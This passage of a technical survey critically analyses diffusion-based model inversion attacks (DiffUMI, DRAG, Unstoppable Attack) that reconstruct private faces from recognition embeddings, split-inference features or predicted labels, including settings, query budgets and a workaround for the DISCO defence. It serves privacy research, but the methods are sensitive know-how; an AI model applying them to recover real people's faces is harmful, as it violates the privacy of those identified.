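An attacker can search for the x_T that minimises a loss L on the finished image, for example −log p(y | G(x_T)) for a target label y. The chain rule gives the gradient:

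∇L(x_T) = J_Tᵀ ⋯ J₂ᵀ J₁ᵀ · ∇L(x₀)

Jₜ is the Jacobian of step t, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. To compute the product, the attacker runs the noise predictor T times, keeps the internal activations of every run, and works backward through all of them. Storing the activations makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of steps. The attacker can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later, which takes longer, or by choosing a sampler with fewer steps.

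Guidance at each step avoids backpropagating through the long sampling chain, because it needs only the gradient of the loss on the clean-image estimate x̂₀. Each gradient passes through the noise predictor once, so memory use is the same for 20 steps as for 1,000. The loss can be any differentiable measure of the distance between x̂₀ and the attacker's goal, with or without a classifier. A similar division exists for flow-based models, which turn noise into images along a smooth deterministic path. *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026) separates guidance methods, which modify the sampling process, from optimal-control methods, some of which compute gradients along the path.

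A search over the starting noise tests finished images on the target model, so its gradient is accurate for the image the attacker will get, but it controls only the starting point. If x_T drifts away from typical Gaussian draws, as an optimised GAN latent does, the denoising steps can enlarge the error. Guidance at each step can correct the image throughout denoising, but the early corrections rely on a blurred estimate of the face. If they are too strong, they also push x_t away from the kind of noisy image the predictor was trained on for that step.

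### Searching from a class label

Zheng appears to have been the first to try inverting a classifier by optimising the starting noise, x_T, of a diffusion model. Because the sampler was stochastic, Zheng drew the noise for all 600 steps in advance and held it fixed, so that the image depended only on x_T. The gradient had to pass through every step, which Zheng judged feasible on a computer with more than 256 GB of memory.

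The experiment used the Olivetti Faces, 400 photographs of 40 people. Zheng trained the target model, a VGG11 network, to recognise all 40 and deliberately overfitted it. Zheng then trained the diffusion model on the 200 photographs of 20 of these people and attacked the other 20. The diffusion model was therefore small and built for the experiment, but its training did not depend on the target model.

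Zheng tabulated results for two target people. An evaluation classifier, a small network with better validation accuracy than the target model, gave the diffusion model's reconstruction of the first person a confidence of 0.9077 for the correct label and its reconstruction of the second 0.0000. For the first person, a GAN-based attack reached 0.0030 and a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, reached 0.1069. All three methods failed on the second person.

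These two numbers are not a usable estimate of attack accuracy. If the reconstructions were unrelated to their targets and the evaluation classifier spread its answers evenly over 40 labels, at least one of the two would still be given the right label about 5% of the time. The public and private photographs also came from the same small collection, which removes the mismatch between datasets that weakens most attacks. A diffusion model trained on 200 photographs probably learns little beyond the 20 people in them.

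The search also produced different faces at different learning rates, although the loss settled at every rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10¹⁰. For two of the published images, the search stopped at a loss of about 1.3, which corresponds to a target-model probability of about 27%, so even the target model did not classify them confidently. Zheng suggested replacing the sampler with DDIM to reduce memory use.

### Searching from a face embedding

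The most thorough test of starting-noise optimisation is *DiffUMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attack on face recognition models. The latest version of the paper, from 2026, renames the attack DiffMI, but the older name avoids confusion with Diff-MI, an unrelated attack on classifiers by Li and colleagues.

DiffUMI starts from the embedding of a private photograph and looks for a face with the same embedding. The embedding gives the attacker far more information than a label does. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas an embedding from the recognition model ArcFace consists of 512 numbers computed from a photograph of the target person. A classifier's weights hold further information about each person, but they were trained only to distinguish the people in the training set from one another. Because the target person need not appear in the recognition model's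 training data, a good reconstruction shows how much an embedding reveals rather than what the model retained from training.

Let F be the recognition model, e the target embedding, and G an unconditional diffusion model pretrained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The attack maximises the cosine similarity

cos(F(G(x_T + δ)), e), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ b

where δ is the change to the starting noise and b limits its size. It does this in three stages.

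To find reliable starting noise, Wang and colleagues draw samples at random and keep those that pass two filters. D'Agostino's K² test checks whether the skewness and kurtosis of a sample's 196,608 numbers (three colour channels of 256 × 256 pixels) fit a normal distribution. A face detector then checks that the noise leads to a recognisable face. With both thresholds at 0.999, only 0.06% of the samples pass both filters. Collecting 1,000 takes about 2.7 hours, and the attacker can reuse them for every later target.

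The K² test probably contributes little. All the draws come from a true Gaussian, so the test's p-value is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.999 keeps about one draw in a thousand, with skewness and kurtosis very close to a Gaussian's. On one protected model, accuracy was 82.8% with unfiltered noise, 82.5% with the K² test alone and 84.4% with both filters.

The attack passes the 1,000 stored faces through the target model and keeps the three whose embeddings are closest to e as candidates. It keeps more than one because the closest face at the start is not always the closest at the end. Accuracy was 81.1% with one candidate, 84.4% with three and 85.2% with five.

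The attack then improves the candidates in order of rank. It uses APGD, an adversarial attack algorithm that takes gradient steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the allowed distance, b. Each candidate gets at most 100 steps, with b = 35 for most models and 25 for the oldest, FaceNet. The search stops early when the similarity reaches 0.98 or 0.99, a threshold that the researchers estimated from real photographs. Early stopping cut the running time from 530 to 256 seconds per face and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

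#### Why the bound matters

A shift of 35 moves the starting noise about 35 standard deviations along the direction that the search has chosen, because Gaussian draws have a standard deviation of 1 along any single direction. The shift is small relative to the whole noise, which typically has length √196,608, or about 443. It changes each number by about 0.08 on average and, if it is perpendicular to the noise, increases the total length by only 0.3%. Such an input almost certainly never appeared in the noise predictor's training, and the error can grow as denoising proceeds. Wang and colleagues describe the results as halos, patchy textures and double contours.

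They also tested APGD on the diffusion model without their other strategies, starting from either a single random noise sample or the best of 1,000. The table shows the results on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of web photographs, with ArcFace as the target. Each figure is the Type II accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which a recognition model matches the reconstruction to a photograph of the same person other than the one used to compute the embedding. The last column is the average accuracy across the three recognition models that the attack did not optimise against.

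| Attack | Image prior | ArcFace itself | Three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain APGD, random start | Diffusion | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Plain APGD, best of 1,000 | Diffusion | 99.6% | 77.4% |
| MAP²V, training-free | GAN | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Attack with a trained StyleGAN | GAN | 77.8% | 53.7% |
| Attack with a trained deconvolution network | None | 99.0% | 93.6% |
| DiffUMI | Diffusion | 99.6% | 93.1% |

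Plain APGD reached nearly the same similarity to the target as DiffUMI, but much of that similarity was specific to ArcFace. From a random start, the diffusion model did worse than the GAN-based MAP²V. Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model was therefore not enough to improve the attack, and most of DiffUMI's advantage came from how it controlled the search.

Limiting each number in the noise to a change of 0.15, instead of limiting the total length of the shift, reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 75.3% but barely changed the similarity to the target embedding. The per-number limit is looser, allowing a total shift of up to 66. Raising the length limit b from 35 to 40 increased accuracy to 86.1% but left more visible noise in the images.

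#### Results on protected models

Wang and colleagues attacked two ordinary recognition models, ArcFace and FaceNet, and two designed to resist inversion, DCTDP and PartialFace. For the two protected models, Type II accuracy ranged from 84.42% to 92.87% across LFW and CelebA-HQ, 4.01 to 9.82 percentage points above MAP²V. Random faces from the diffusion model scored below 1% on LFW, so the matches did not come from generic resemblance.

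These averages include the model under attack, on which DiffUMI nearly always succeeds. Excluding it lowers the range for the protected models to 79.6–90.7%. The match threshold is also set where false matches and missed matches are equally common, which is far more lenient than the settings of most large systems. On LFW, the lowest success rate was 74.5%, against FaceNet, which has no special protection. DiffUMI's lead over MAP²V there was only 1.4 points.

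The image quality results were mixed. With ArcFace as the target, DiffUMI had the best FID, 57.5 against 89.1 for MAP²V and 70.7 for the attack with a trained StyleGAN, but its LPIPS distance of 0.64 was the worst of the four methods compared. Its reconstructions therefore look more like the private photographs as a set, but differ more from the particular photograph behind the embedding. This is consistent with recognition training, which teaches a model to leave lighting, pose and background out of the embedding.

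#### Black-box access

In the black-box setting, the attacker has the target embedding and can query the recognition model but cannot compute gradients. DiffUMI replaces APGD with GreedyPixel, a greedy search that makes small local changes to the noise and keeps those that raise the similarity. In attacks against PartialFace on LFW, ArcFace recognised about 40% of people from their reconstructions after 20,000 queries. Gains slowed after 100,000 queries, and accuracy ended slightly below the white-box result. Two coarser black-box methods produced no successful reconstructions. A service that limits or logs queries could notice an attack of this size, whereas the white-box version needs only about 1,300 model evaluations per face.

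#### Human judges and identity overlap

Ten participants judged reconstructions made from PartialFace embeddings. Asked whether the reconstruction and the target showed the same person, they were right 71.5% of the time on LFW. Asked to pick the matching person from three candidates, each shown in two photographs, they were right 80.5% of the time on LFW and 81% on CelebA-HQ. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the researchers used people who resembled the target as the wrong candidates. The three-way choice is better evidence, because a participant inclined to answer "yes" could do well on the simpler question. Ten people is a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the machine scores come only from patterns invisible to humans.

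The diffusion model may also have been trained on images of the people being attacked. CelebA-HQ and LFW both contain celebrities, and Wang and colleagues found that 8 of the 100 LFW people they attacked also appear in CelebA-HQ, in 26 of its 30,000 images. This overlap cannot explain the results. On PartialFace, even if the attack scored 100% on all eight, it would still average 83.1% on the other 92, compared with the reported 84.4% for all 100.

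The researchers also argue that familiarity helps little, because attacks on people from CelebA-HQ itself were only marginally better than attacks on LFW. This holds for three of the four models, but for FaceNet, Type II accuracy was 84.7% on CelebA-HQ and 74.5% on LFW. The two sets also differ in image quality, so the comparison does not show whether image quality or familiarity caused the gap. In a separate test of the generator's demographic imbalance, accuracy was 93.6% for 20 people from racial minorities and 96.6% for 20 older people, compared with 94.7% overall.

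#### An independent test

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tests DiffUMI on 200 faces from CelebA, alongside three attacks that use no diffusion model. One searches the latent space of a StyleGAN2, one uses a trained generator, and one solves for the embedding algebraically from similarity scores. All four succeeded against face recognition embeddings, at rates between 67% and 100%. The test confirms that such embeddings can be inverted, but it does not show that a diffusion prior is necessary.

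George and colleagues then attacked embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, general image models trained without identity labels. DiffUMI's success rate was at or near zero on all four, and the other attacks reached at most 9%. The CLIP and ArcFace embeddings both had 512 numbers, so success depends on how much of an embedding describes identity, not just on its length. The diffusion model can generate a realistic face but cannot supply identity information missing from the embedding. George and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the prior and the search budget, so a failed attack does not prove that an embedding is private.

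George and colleagues report keeping about 10% of their starting noises, while the original study kept 0.06% with the same stated thresholds. This difference affects how closely the two studies can be compared. Their targets also came from CelebA, from which CelebA-HQ was made, so the generator's training data may include some of the same people.

### Guiding every step from intermediate features

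In split inference, a phone or other device runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the resulting features, rather than the original photograph, to a server that runs the remaining layers. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) tests whether a curious server could recover the photograph from those features, using the unmodified text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the prior. The attack reconstructs one particular input, not the typical look of a training class, so it is not model inversion in the sense used for classifiers. It does show how well gradient guidance at each step can steer a large pretrained model.

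The attack assumes that the server knows the features h and the weights of f, the client's part of the network. This is realistic because many applications use a public encoder such as CLIP without changing it. At each step, the attack decodes the current estimate of the clean image, x̂₀, passes it through f, and computes the distance between f(x̂₀) and h. The gradient of this distance steers the next step.

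Three additions keep the guidance stable. First, the attack limits the size of each gradient and smooths successive gradients with Adam, a standard optimiser. Second, it mixes the resulting direction with the sampler's fresh noise, in a ratio of one to four by default, and rescales the mixture to the normal length of the noise at that step. This prevents a strong gradient from moving the image outside the noise level that the predictor is meant to handle. Third, it runs each sampling step 16 times, adding a little noise back after each run, which gives the guidance more chances to correct early mistakes. With 250 sampling steps, this makes 4,000 guided updates.

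If the guidance is too weak, the image does not match the features, and if it is too strong, the image matches them but looks less realistic.

Lei and colleagues compared DRAG with GLASS, which searches a StyleGAN's latent space for an image with matching features, and with two attacks that use no pretrained generator. On features from layer 12 of a CLIP model, the deepest they tested, DRAG's LPIPS distance was 0.19, compared with 0.58 for GLASS and about 0.60 for the others. On shallow layers the order reversed. At layer 3, an attack that uses an untrained network as its prior reached 0.021, while DRAG reached 0.037. Shallow features still determine most of the image, so a strong prior adds little and may even pull the result away from the original. Deep features determine less of it, and the prior fills in what is missing.

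The comparison favoured GLASS in one respect, because it used a GAN trained on faces or one trained on ImageNet, whichever matched the test images. GLASS did about as well as DRAG on faces but left visible artefacts on the more varied images. DRAG took 33 minutes per attack, while GLASS took 21 with its face GAN and 97 with its ImageNet GAN. The test covered only 10 images from each of three datasets, so small differences between methods mean little, though the gap at layer 12 is large.

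The choice of prior still mattered. When Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, the LPIPS distance at layer 12 rose from 0.19 to 0.49. This was still better than the other attacks at that layer, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. At layer 9, however, the bedroom model scored 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the untrained-network attack, so the badly matched prior was worse there than a generic one.

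Two defences, DISCO and NoPeek, weakened DRAG but did not stop it. DISCO removes some feature channels before transmission. At DISCO's strongest setting, DRAG's LPIPS distance rose to 0.74, worse than GLASS. The distance fell to 0.38 after the attacker learned to ignore channels with unusually small values, which were likely to be the removed ones. NoPeek trains the network to reduce the statistical dependence between images and features, and DRAG's distance against it was also 0.38. The defences reduced classification accuracy on ImageNet by about two percentage points. Shuffling the order of the image patches also damaged the reconstructions, although some kept recognisable features of the original.

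DRAG's success depends on how much the server receives. The CLIP model represents a 224 × 224 image as 197 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 151,000 numbers in total, slightly more than the number of colour values in the image. By contrast, George and colleagues found that a single 512-number vector from a CLIP model revealed almost nothing recognisable about a face.

Later work reduces computation by giving up the training-free approach. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) trains a module that translates features into the latent space of a pretrained generator and reconstructs the image in a single step. Training needs only a few image-feature pairs, and the attacker does not need the client's weights.

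### Text-to-image models and private labels

Nobody appears to have measured how well an attacker can steer a large text-to-image model toward a private class label. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) includes two diffusion-based attacks on classifiers in its comparison, Diff-MI and Unstoppable Attack, and both train a diffusion model on labels from the target model. Training-free diffusion attacks usually start with more than a label. In *PriDM*, for example, Pang, Rao and colleagues recover the hidden parts of masked private images, so the attacker already has part of each image.

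The components for such an attack exist. Lei and colleagues build on Universal Guidance, which steers a fixed diffusion model with the gradient of another network. Others have used Universal Guidance with face identities. An attacker could prompt Stable Diffusion for a portrait, use classifier-free guidance to follow the prompt, and add the target model's gradient for the private label at every denoising step.

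This is harder than DRAG for several reasons. The text encoder has no word for the private label, so the prompt can describe only a generic portrait, and all information specific to the person must come from the target model's scores. Early in sampling, those scores are computed on a blurred average face, and the attacker has no embedding or feature grid to check the result against. Target models also assign high scores to some images that do not show the person, and a more flexible prior could produce more of them.

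The result would also be hard to measure. Researchers usually attack classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities, and the web images used to train a text-to-image model may include many photographs of the same people. A recognisable reconstruction could then come from the generator's own training data, with the target model only guiding the generator to the right person. A fair test would need private people whose photographs were not in that data, which is hard to guarantee when it contains billions of images.

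### Arguments for and against training-free priors

The main argument for leaving the diffusion model unchanged is that it can be reused. Wang and colleagues used one diffusion model and one pool of starting noises against all four recognition models. The trained deconvolution network in their comparison was slightly more accurate against ArcFace, but it worked only for that model, and training it took 6.4 million queries and 1.5 days on two GPUs.

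Reusing a pretrained model saves computation only for small numbers of faces. DiffUMI spends between 98 and 256 seconds on each face, while the training run took about 259,000 processor-seconds. If a trained network needs almost no computation per face, DiffUMI uses less computation only up to about 1,000 to 2,600 faces per recognition model. Someone who has stolen a large database of embeddings would use less computation by training a dedicated generator. A training-free attack suits someone who wants a few faces or is attacking many different models.

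An unmodified prior cannot learn the target model's weaknesses during training. Struppek and colleagues suspected that GANs customised to one classifier learn to produce images that fool it, which a fixed generator would avoid. But the search can still exploit those weaknesses, as plain APGD did in the DiffUMI experiments. Wang and colleagues argue that a diffusion model gives the search more freedom, because its starting noise has almost 200,000 dimensions, compared with about 512 in StyleGAN's intermediate space, and because it does not need the truncation that keeps StyleGAN's images close to an average. This freedom also gives the search more ways to raise the score without improving the likeness, so the attacker has to restrict the search with a bound.

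The strongest objection to a fixed prior is that it models faces but contains no information about the target model's labels, so the search has to extract everything about the person through gradients. Li and colleagues instead train a conditional diffusion model to approximate the target classifier's private distribution before the search begins. An embedding or a grid of features can compensate for the prior's lack of information because it determines much of the image. A class label gives the search only a score to increase, and Zheng's two test cases are too few to show how often that is enough.

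## Training a diffusion model on the target's own labels

An attacker can train a generator conditioned on the private labels instead of relying on a search to extract everything about a person. Unstoppable Attack, the label-only attack by Liu and colleagues, trains a conditional diffusion model on public faces that the target model has labelled, then samples from it with classifier-free guidance. It appears to be the only model inversion attack with published measurements of how the guidance strength w changes the result.

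### From predicted labels to a reconstruction

The attacker needs to know what kind of images the target model classifies and have many public images of that kind. Liu and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network trained on about 34,500 FaceScrub photographs of 530 actors, resized to 64 × 64 pixels, with about 8,600 more held back for testing. Their public images came from CelebA, cropped to the face so that the diffusion model would not learn backgrounds. They ran every public image through the target model and recorded the label. The network has no output for an unknown person, so it labels every stranger's face as one of the 530 actors.

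The diffusion model then trains on these pairs with the usual noise-prediction loss. The network turns the label into a learned vector, adds it to the encoding of the noise step, and passes the sum to each of its downsampling and upsampling blocks. Training omits the label with probability p = 0.1, so the same network also learns the unconditional estimate that guidance needs. The noising process has 1,500 steps. One training round took 33 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, or about a week for the full 300 rounds.

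To reconstruct a face, the attacker gives the network random noise and the target label l, and samples with w = 4:

ε̃ = 5 · ε_θ(xₜ, t, l) − 4 · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

The attacker then corrects the brightness of the finished image by raising every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ = 2.3. This leaves black and white unchanged and darkens everything between them. For example, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.20.

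Finally, the attacker uses the target model to filter the results. The attacker crops and flips each image at random many times, submits every version, and keeps the images that receive the label l most often. Plug & Play Attacks end with a similar filter, but they average the target model's scores. This attack instead uses the share of versions that receive the label as a rough substitute for a score, which requires more queries.

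### How strangers' faces carry information about a private person

Liu and colleagues explain the idea with handwritten digits. If the target model can only classify the digits 0 to 4, it tends to label a 7 or a 9 as 1, so an attacker who has no images of 1 can learn something about 1 from 7s and 9s. Public images that the target model gives the same label share the features it associates with that label.

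Let F(x) be the label that the target model assigns to image x, and let l be the target person's label. The conditional diffusion model learns the distribution of public faces for which F(x) = l, which is the public image prior restricted to the region labeled l. The attack gets its information from the location of that region. With 530 possible labels, each label provides at most about 9 bits, so the roughly 196,000 public images in the main test provide up to 1.8 million bits, or about 3,300 per private person. The actual amount is lower because the labels are unevenly distributed and similar faces tend to get the same label.

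Guidance uses this information at every noise level. In an ideal case, where the network learns both noise estimates perfectly, their difference gives the gradient of

log p(l | xₜ), where p(l | xₜ) = ∫ 1[F(x₀) = l] · p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀

The term 1[F(x₀) = l] is 1 if the target model gives x₀ the label l and 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the share of public faces that the target model would label l, among those that could have produced the noisy image xₜ. This is the noise-tolerant version of the target model that an attacker using classifier guidance lacks. Training on predicted labels produces it without private photographs or the target model's gradients, though only for faces like those in the public set.

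A weakness of this method is that a predicted label does not show how confident the target model was, so a face that barely resembles the person counts as much as a close lookalike. PLG-MI and Diff-MI avoid this by keeping only the top-ranked public images for each label, but ranking them requires more output than a label-only service returns. Li and colleagues argue that these images share structure with the private class as the target model represents it.

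The other weakness is that the model learns to generate a typical lookalike rather than the person, and during sampling only extrapolation with the guidance scale w can close that gap. Diff-MI does not extrapolate, because its pretraining loss always includes the label and therefore never trains the unconditional estimate.

### The main test

CelebA and FaceScrub have 296 people in common, and Liu and colleagues removed all 6,878 images of them from CelebA. To evaluate the reconstructions, they trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the same private photographs as the target model. It recognised 93% of held-out photographs, compared with 84% for the target model. Top-1 accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier assigns to the target label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the target label is among its five most probable. Random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of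 0.2%.

| Attack | Access | Top-1 | Top-5 | KNN distance | FID | LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | White-box | 30.80% | 58.66% | 1,108 | 102.78 | 0.241 |
| PLG-MI | White-box | 56.19% | 82.94% | 1,044 | 131.26 | 0.233 |
| LB-MIA | Label-only | 4.34% | 13.77% | 1,383 | 242.20 | 0.316 |
| Unstoppable Attack | Label-only | 56.13% | 84.54% | 959 | 109.57 | 0.208 |

LB-MIA trains a decoder to turn the target model's output back into an image. It produces only one image per label, and Liu and colleagues gave it only labels instead of the score vectors it was designed for.

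The diffusion model matched PLG-MI on accuracy with far less access to the target model, and it had the lowest KNN distance and LPIPS. To compare the two generators on equal terms, Liu and colleagues did not run the full PLG-MI attack. They trained its GAN on all the public images instead of the best 30 per label, replaced the latent search with direct generation from a label and a random vector, and applied their own filter. The result is good evidence that a diffusion model trained on predicted labels alone can match a conditional GAN trained with the target model's gradients, but it does not show that a label-only attack does as well as the strongest white-box attack on the same data.

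The diffusion model had a better FID than PLG-MI but a worse one than GMI, although GMI's faces matched the right person much less often. Liu and colleagues argue that FID is unreliable here because it relies on Inception v3, which was not built to describe faces, and because the estimate is poor for small sets of images. Their objection is reasonable, but it also weakens the FID evidence that the diffusion model is better than PLG-MI. They prefer LPIPS, but the diffusion model's advantage on that measure depends on the network used to compute it. Against PLG-MI, the advantage was 11% with AlexNet and 3% with VGG.

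The researchers also ran the attack with the 296 shared people left in the public set. Accuracy was 54.15%, slightly lower than without them. The shared people have about 23 photographs each, while each label receives about 380 public images on average. Even if the target model recognised all 23, they would make up about 6% of the images under that label, and training gives them no extra weight. Photographs of the actual person would help an attacker who could identify them, but this attack has no way to do so.

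When the target model was trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the public images showed 5 to 9, the diffusion model reached 76% top-1 accuracy, compared with 40% for LB-MIA. LB-MIA makes one image per label, so its 40% is two digits out of five. The evaluation classifier seems to have had classes for only the five private digits. If so, it gave every image a label from 0 to 4, and a generated 7 could have counted as a correct 1. The earlier GAN experiment of this kind, with KED-MI, used an evaluation classifier with classes for all ten digits to avoid this problem.

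### The effect of brightness correction

The brightness correction raised the attack's top-1 accuracy from 38.32% (γ = 1, no correction) to 56.13%. It also lowered KNN distance from 1,051 to 959 and LPIPS from 0.247 to 0.208. The correction applies the same curve to every pixel of every image, so it adds no information about any person. Its effect must come from making the images look more like the photographs used to train the evaluation classifier.

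The brightness correction affects the comparison with the other attacks. The paper reports no corrected results for GMI or PLG-MI, and without the correction the diffusion model falls 18 points behind PLG-MI. If all the attacks were corrected, some of that gap might remain, or the GANs might gain little because their colours were already right. Measured attack accuracy depends on general properties of the images as well as on identity.

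Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, similarly found that results depend on the evaluation classifier. Two classifiers of the same architecture, one with standard training and one trained to resist adversarial images, recognised the target person at different rates in the same FaceScrub reconstructions. Simple changes to the attacks also raised leakage on FaceScrub by factors of 1.16 to 6.59, so a published accuracy may understate what a better-tuned attack would achieve.

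The researchers attribute the need for correction to the training data. Images with the same label show different people, so the model learns a different noise distribution than it would with true labels and denoises less cleanly. Guidance itself may also be a cause, because it extrapolates pixel values as well as facial features. The researchers compared brightness settings only at w = 4, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

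### What happens as w increases

Liu and colleagues varied w while holding the other settings fixed.

| w | Top-1 | Top-5 | KNN distance | FID | LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.89% | 63.89% | 1,010 | 94.4 | 0.2024 |
| 2 | 41.53% | 74.72% | 985 | 98.4 | 0.2024 |
| 4 | 55.00% | 84.72% | 945 | 108.8 | 0.2060 |
| 6 | 56.25% | 83.75% | 956 | 119.1 | 0.2134 |
| 8 | 57.92% | 84.44% | 966 | 136.4 | 0.2233 |

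Stronger guidance raised top-1 accuracy throughout, but most of the gain came between w = 1 and w = 4, where accuracy rose 21 points and FID rose 14. From w = 4 to w = 8, accuracy rose 3 points and FID rose 28, about 14 times as much FID per point of accuracy.

KNN distance fell until w = 4 and then rose. This is consistent with guidance first moving the reconstructions from the typical lookalike toward the person and then overshooting, though accuracy does not reflect the overshoot.

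LPIPS, by contrast, was the same at w = 1 and w = 2 and worsened at every step after that, so guidance never brought the images perceptually closer to the private photographs in the range tested. KNN distance uses the features of the evaluation classifier, which was trained to tell these 530 people apart, whereas LPIPS uses a general-purpose network. Guidance therefore seems to improve the match on the features that identify a person while leaving the rest of the image the same or worse. Dhariwal and Nichol, and Ho and Salimans, found a similar split between classifier confidence and FID in ImageNet experiments with true labels.

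Guidance has the same effect in face editing, which involves no attack. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses a diffusion model to change attributes such as age in CelebA photographs. Raising its guidance scale from 1 to 5 increased the F1 score for age, which measures how reliably a classifier detects the intended change, from 42.0 to 63.4. Guidance raises classifier scores whenever the classifier can recognize what the label describes, so a rise in attack accuracy with w does not by itself show that the attack has extracted more private information from the target model. The diffusion model acquired that information during training, and w controls how strongly the samples express it.

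#### How precise the numbers are

Top-1 accuracy at w = 4 is 55.00% in this experiment and 56.13% in the main test, which used the same settings. Every accuracy in this experiment is a multiple of 1/720 to within rounding, which suggests that the researchers scored about 720 images for each setting and so did not use all 530 labels equally. With 720 independent images, a difference of less than about five points could be chance. The rise from w = 1 to w = 4 is much larger than that, but the rise from 4 to 8 is not, so accuracy probably levelled off at around w = 4.

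Liu and colleagues chose w = 4 using information that an attacker does not have. They recommend choosing the guidance strength with the help of LPIPS, which compares reconstructions with the private photographs, and they chose γ the same way. An attacker without those photographs would have to guess both settings or carry them over from an experiment on another model, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat optimistic.

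#### The missing control

In Liu and colleagues' formula, w = 0 leaves only the label-conditioned estimate, and w = −1 gives unconditional generation. They left out w = 0 on the mistaken grounds that it means unconditional generation. The mistake is easy to make because on the other common scale, s = 1 + w, the label has no effect at s = 0.

The paper reports no result for w = 0, which would show what the pseudo-labels achieve without guidance. The lowest setting tested, w = 1, already doubles the weight of the conditional estimate. Extrapolating linearly from the accuracies at w = 2 and w = 1 gives about 26% at w = 0, but the trend may not be linear there. The paper also gives no accuracy for faces that skip the final filter. The 56% accuracy therefore combines the effects of pseudo-label training, guidance, brightness correction and filtering, and the experiments isolate only the brightness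 correction.

#### How often to drop the label

The guidance formula requires good conditional and unconditional estimates, and the rate p at which training drops the label sets how much the network trains on each. Accuracy was 44.4% at p = 0, 55.00% at p = 0.1, 42.36% at p = 0.2, and 42.78% at a higher rate.

The drop between 0.1 and 0.2 is surprisingly steep. On ImageNet, Ho and Salimans found that the two rates worked about equally well and that performance dropped only at 0.5. One explanation is that pseudo-labels are noisier than true labels, so the network needs more labelled examples to learn them. The 13-point difference is too large to come from the choice of 720 images, but it could also come from variation between training runs. Each value of p requires a new network, and the paper gives one result per value.

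The result at p = 0 is hard to interpret. A network that never trained without labels has no proper unconditional estimate, yet sampling at w = 4 would subtract four times whatever the network returned when the label was missing. If the researchers instead sampled without guidance for this row, then 44.4% is the missing result for w = 0. But 44.4% is higher than the 33.89% at w = 1, which goes against the trend in the other rows. The KNN distance at p = 0 is also unusually low, at 769, while every other setting in the guidance and label-dropping tests lies between 945 and 1,010. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that a low KNN distance does not guarantee an effective attack.

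### Whose faces come out best

The attack did better on labels that received more public images. On labels with more than 750 images, the diffusion model reached 68.18% top-1 and 91.06% top-5 accuracy, clearly beating PLG-MI.

A label may receive many public images because the target model has learned that person well, so the count reflects more than the amount of training data, and collecting more faces would not necessarily raise the attack's accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested the target model on randomly cropped and flipped held-out photographs of four people. It was right 13.5%, 25%, 54% and 58.7% of the time, and the people it recognised better also received more public images. It recognised none of the unaltered test photographs of the person it recognised least often. The best reconstruction of that person kept the right label in only 38% of random transformations, and those of the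 other three did better.

The attack also improved when the whole target model improved:

| Target model | Accuracy on real photographs | Attack top-1 | Attack top-5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 83.82% | 56.13% | 84.54% | 109.6 |
| VGG16 | 88.22% | 66.6% | 90.36% | 108.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.68% | 74.8% | 93.76% | 101.1 |

A six-point rise in recognition accuracy came with a rise of nearly 19 points in attack accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' theorem links predictive power to leakage for an ideal white-box attacker, and these results suggest that the link also holds for an attacker who sees only labels. However, the comparison covers only three models, which differ in architecture as well as accuracy. Perceptual similarity, measured by LPIPS, hardly changed between the small network and VGG16 despite the difference in accuracy.

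*From Head to Tail* (2025) notes that label-only attacks need at least one public image that the target model assigns to the target label, either as a starting point for a search or as training data. People whose labels receive no public images are therefore out of reach. With thousands of private labels, finding an image for each one can take a very large number of queries, so *From Head to Tail* instead proposes exposing as many people as possible with few queries. It calls the labels that receive the most public images attack-sensitive. Some labels are sensitive only with a particular public dataset, so a person's exposure depends partly on which public images the attacker has.

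Liu and colleagues call their attack unstoppable because it needs only the predicted label, which any working classifier has to return. They tested no defended model, and their argument overlooks that the attack depends on labels for strangers, while a service only has to give correct labels for the people it knows. A face recognition service that refused to name unfamiliar faces would remain useful and would withhold most of the attack's training data. The attacker also has to submit about 200,000 different faces, which a service that monitors its users would easily notice, unless the attacker runs the model privately.

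### Changing w during sampling

Unstoppable Attack uses the same w at all 1,500 steps. Research on ordinary image generation suggests that this is rarely the best choice. Jiang and Ma derived the exact output density for deterministic samplers. It includes a penalty for disagreement between the conditional and unconditional scores, weighted by the noise rate at each step. Under a common linear schedule, the noise rate is about 200 times higher at the noisy end than at the clean end, and the schedule of Liu and colleagues rises by the same factor, from 0.0001 to 0.02. Jiang and Ma conclude that a constant w concentrates guidance on the early steps, which settle layout and colour, and leaves fine details under-refined.

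The factor of 200 overstates the imbalance, because the disagreement fades as noise increases. Suppose the conditional and unconditional distributions are Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by d. After noising, the squared difference between their scores is ᾱₜ · d², so each step's contribution is proportional to the noise rate times ᾱₜ. For the schedule in their example, this product is largest where ᾱₜ is about 0.6, when more than half of the image's variance remains. In this simple case, guidance acts mostly at middle noise levels and very little at the start.

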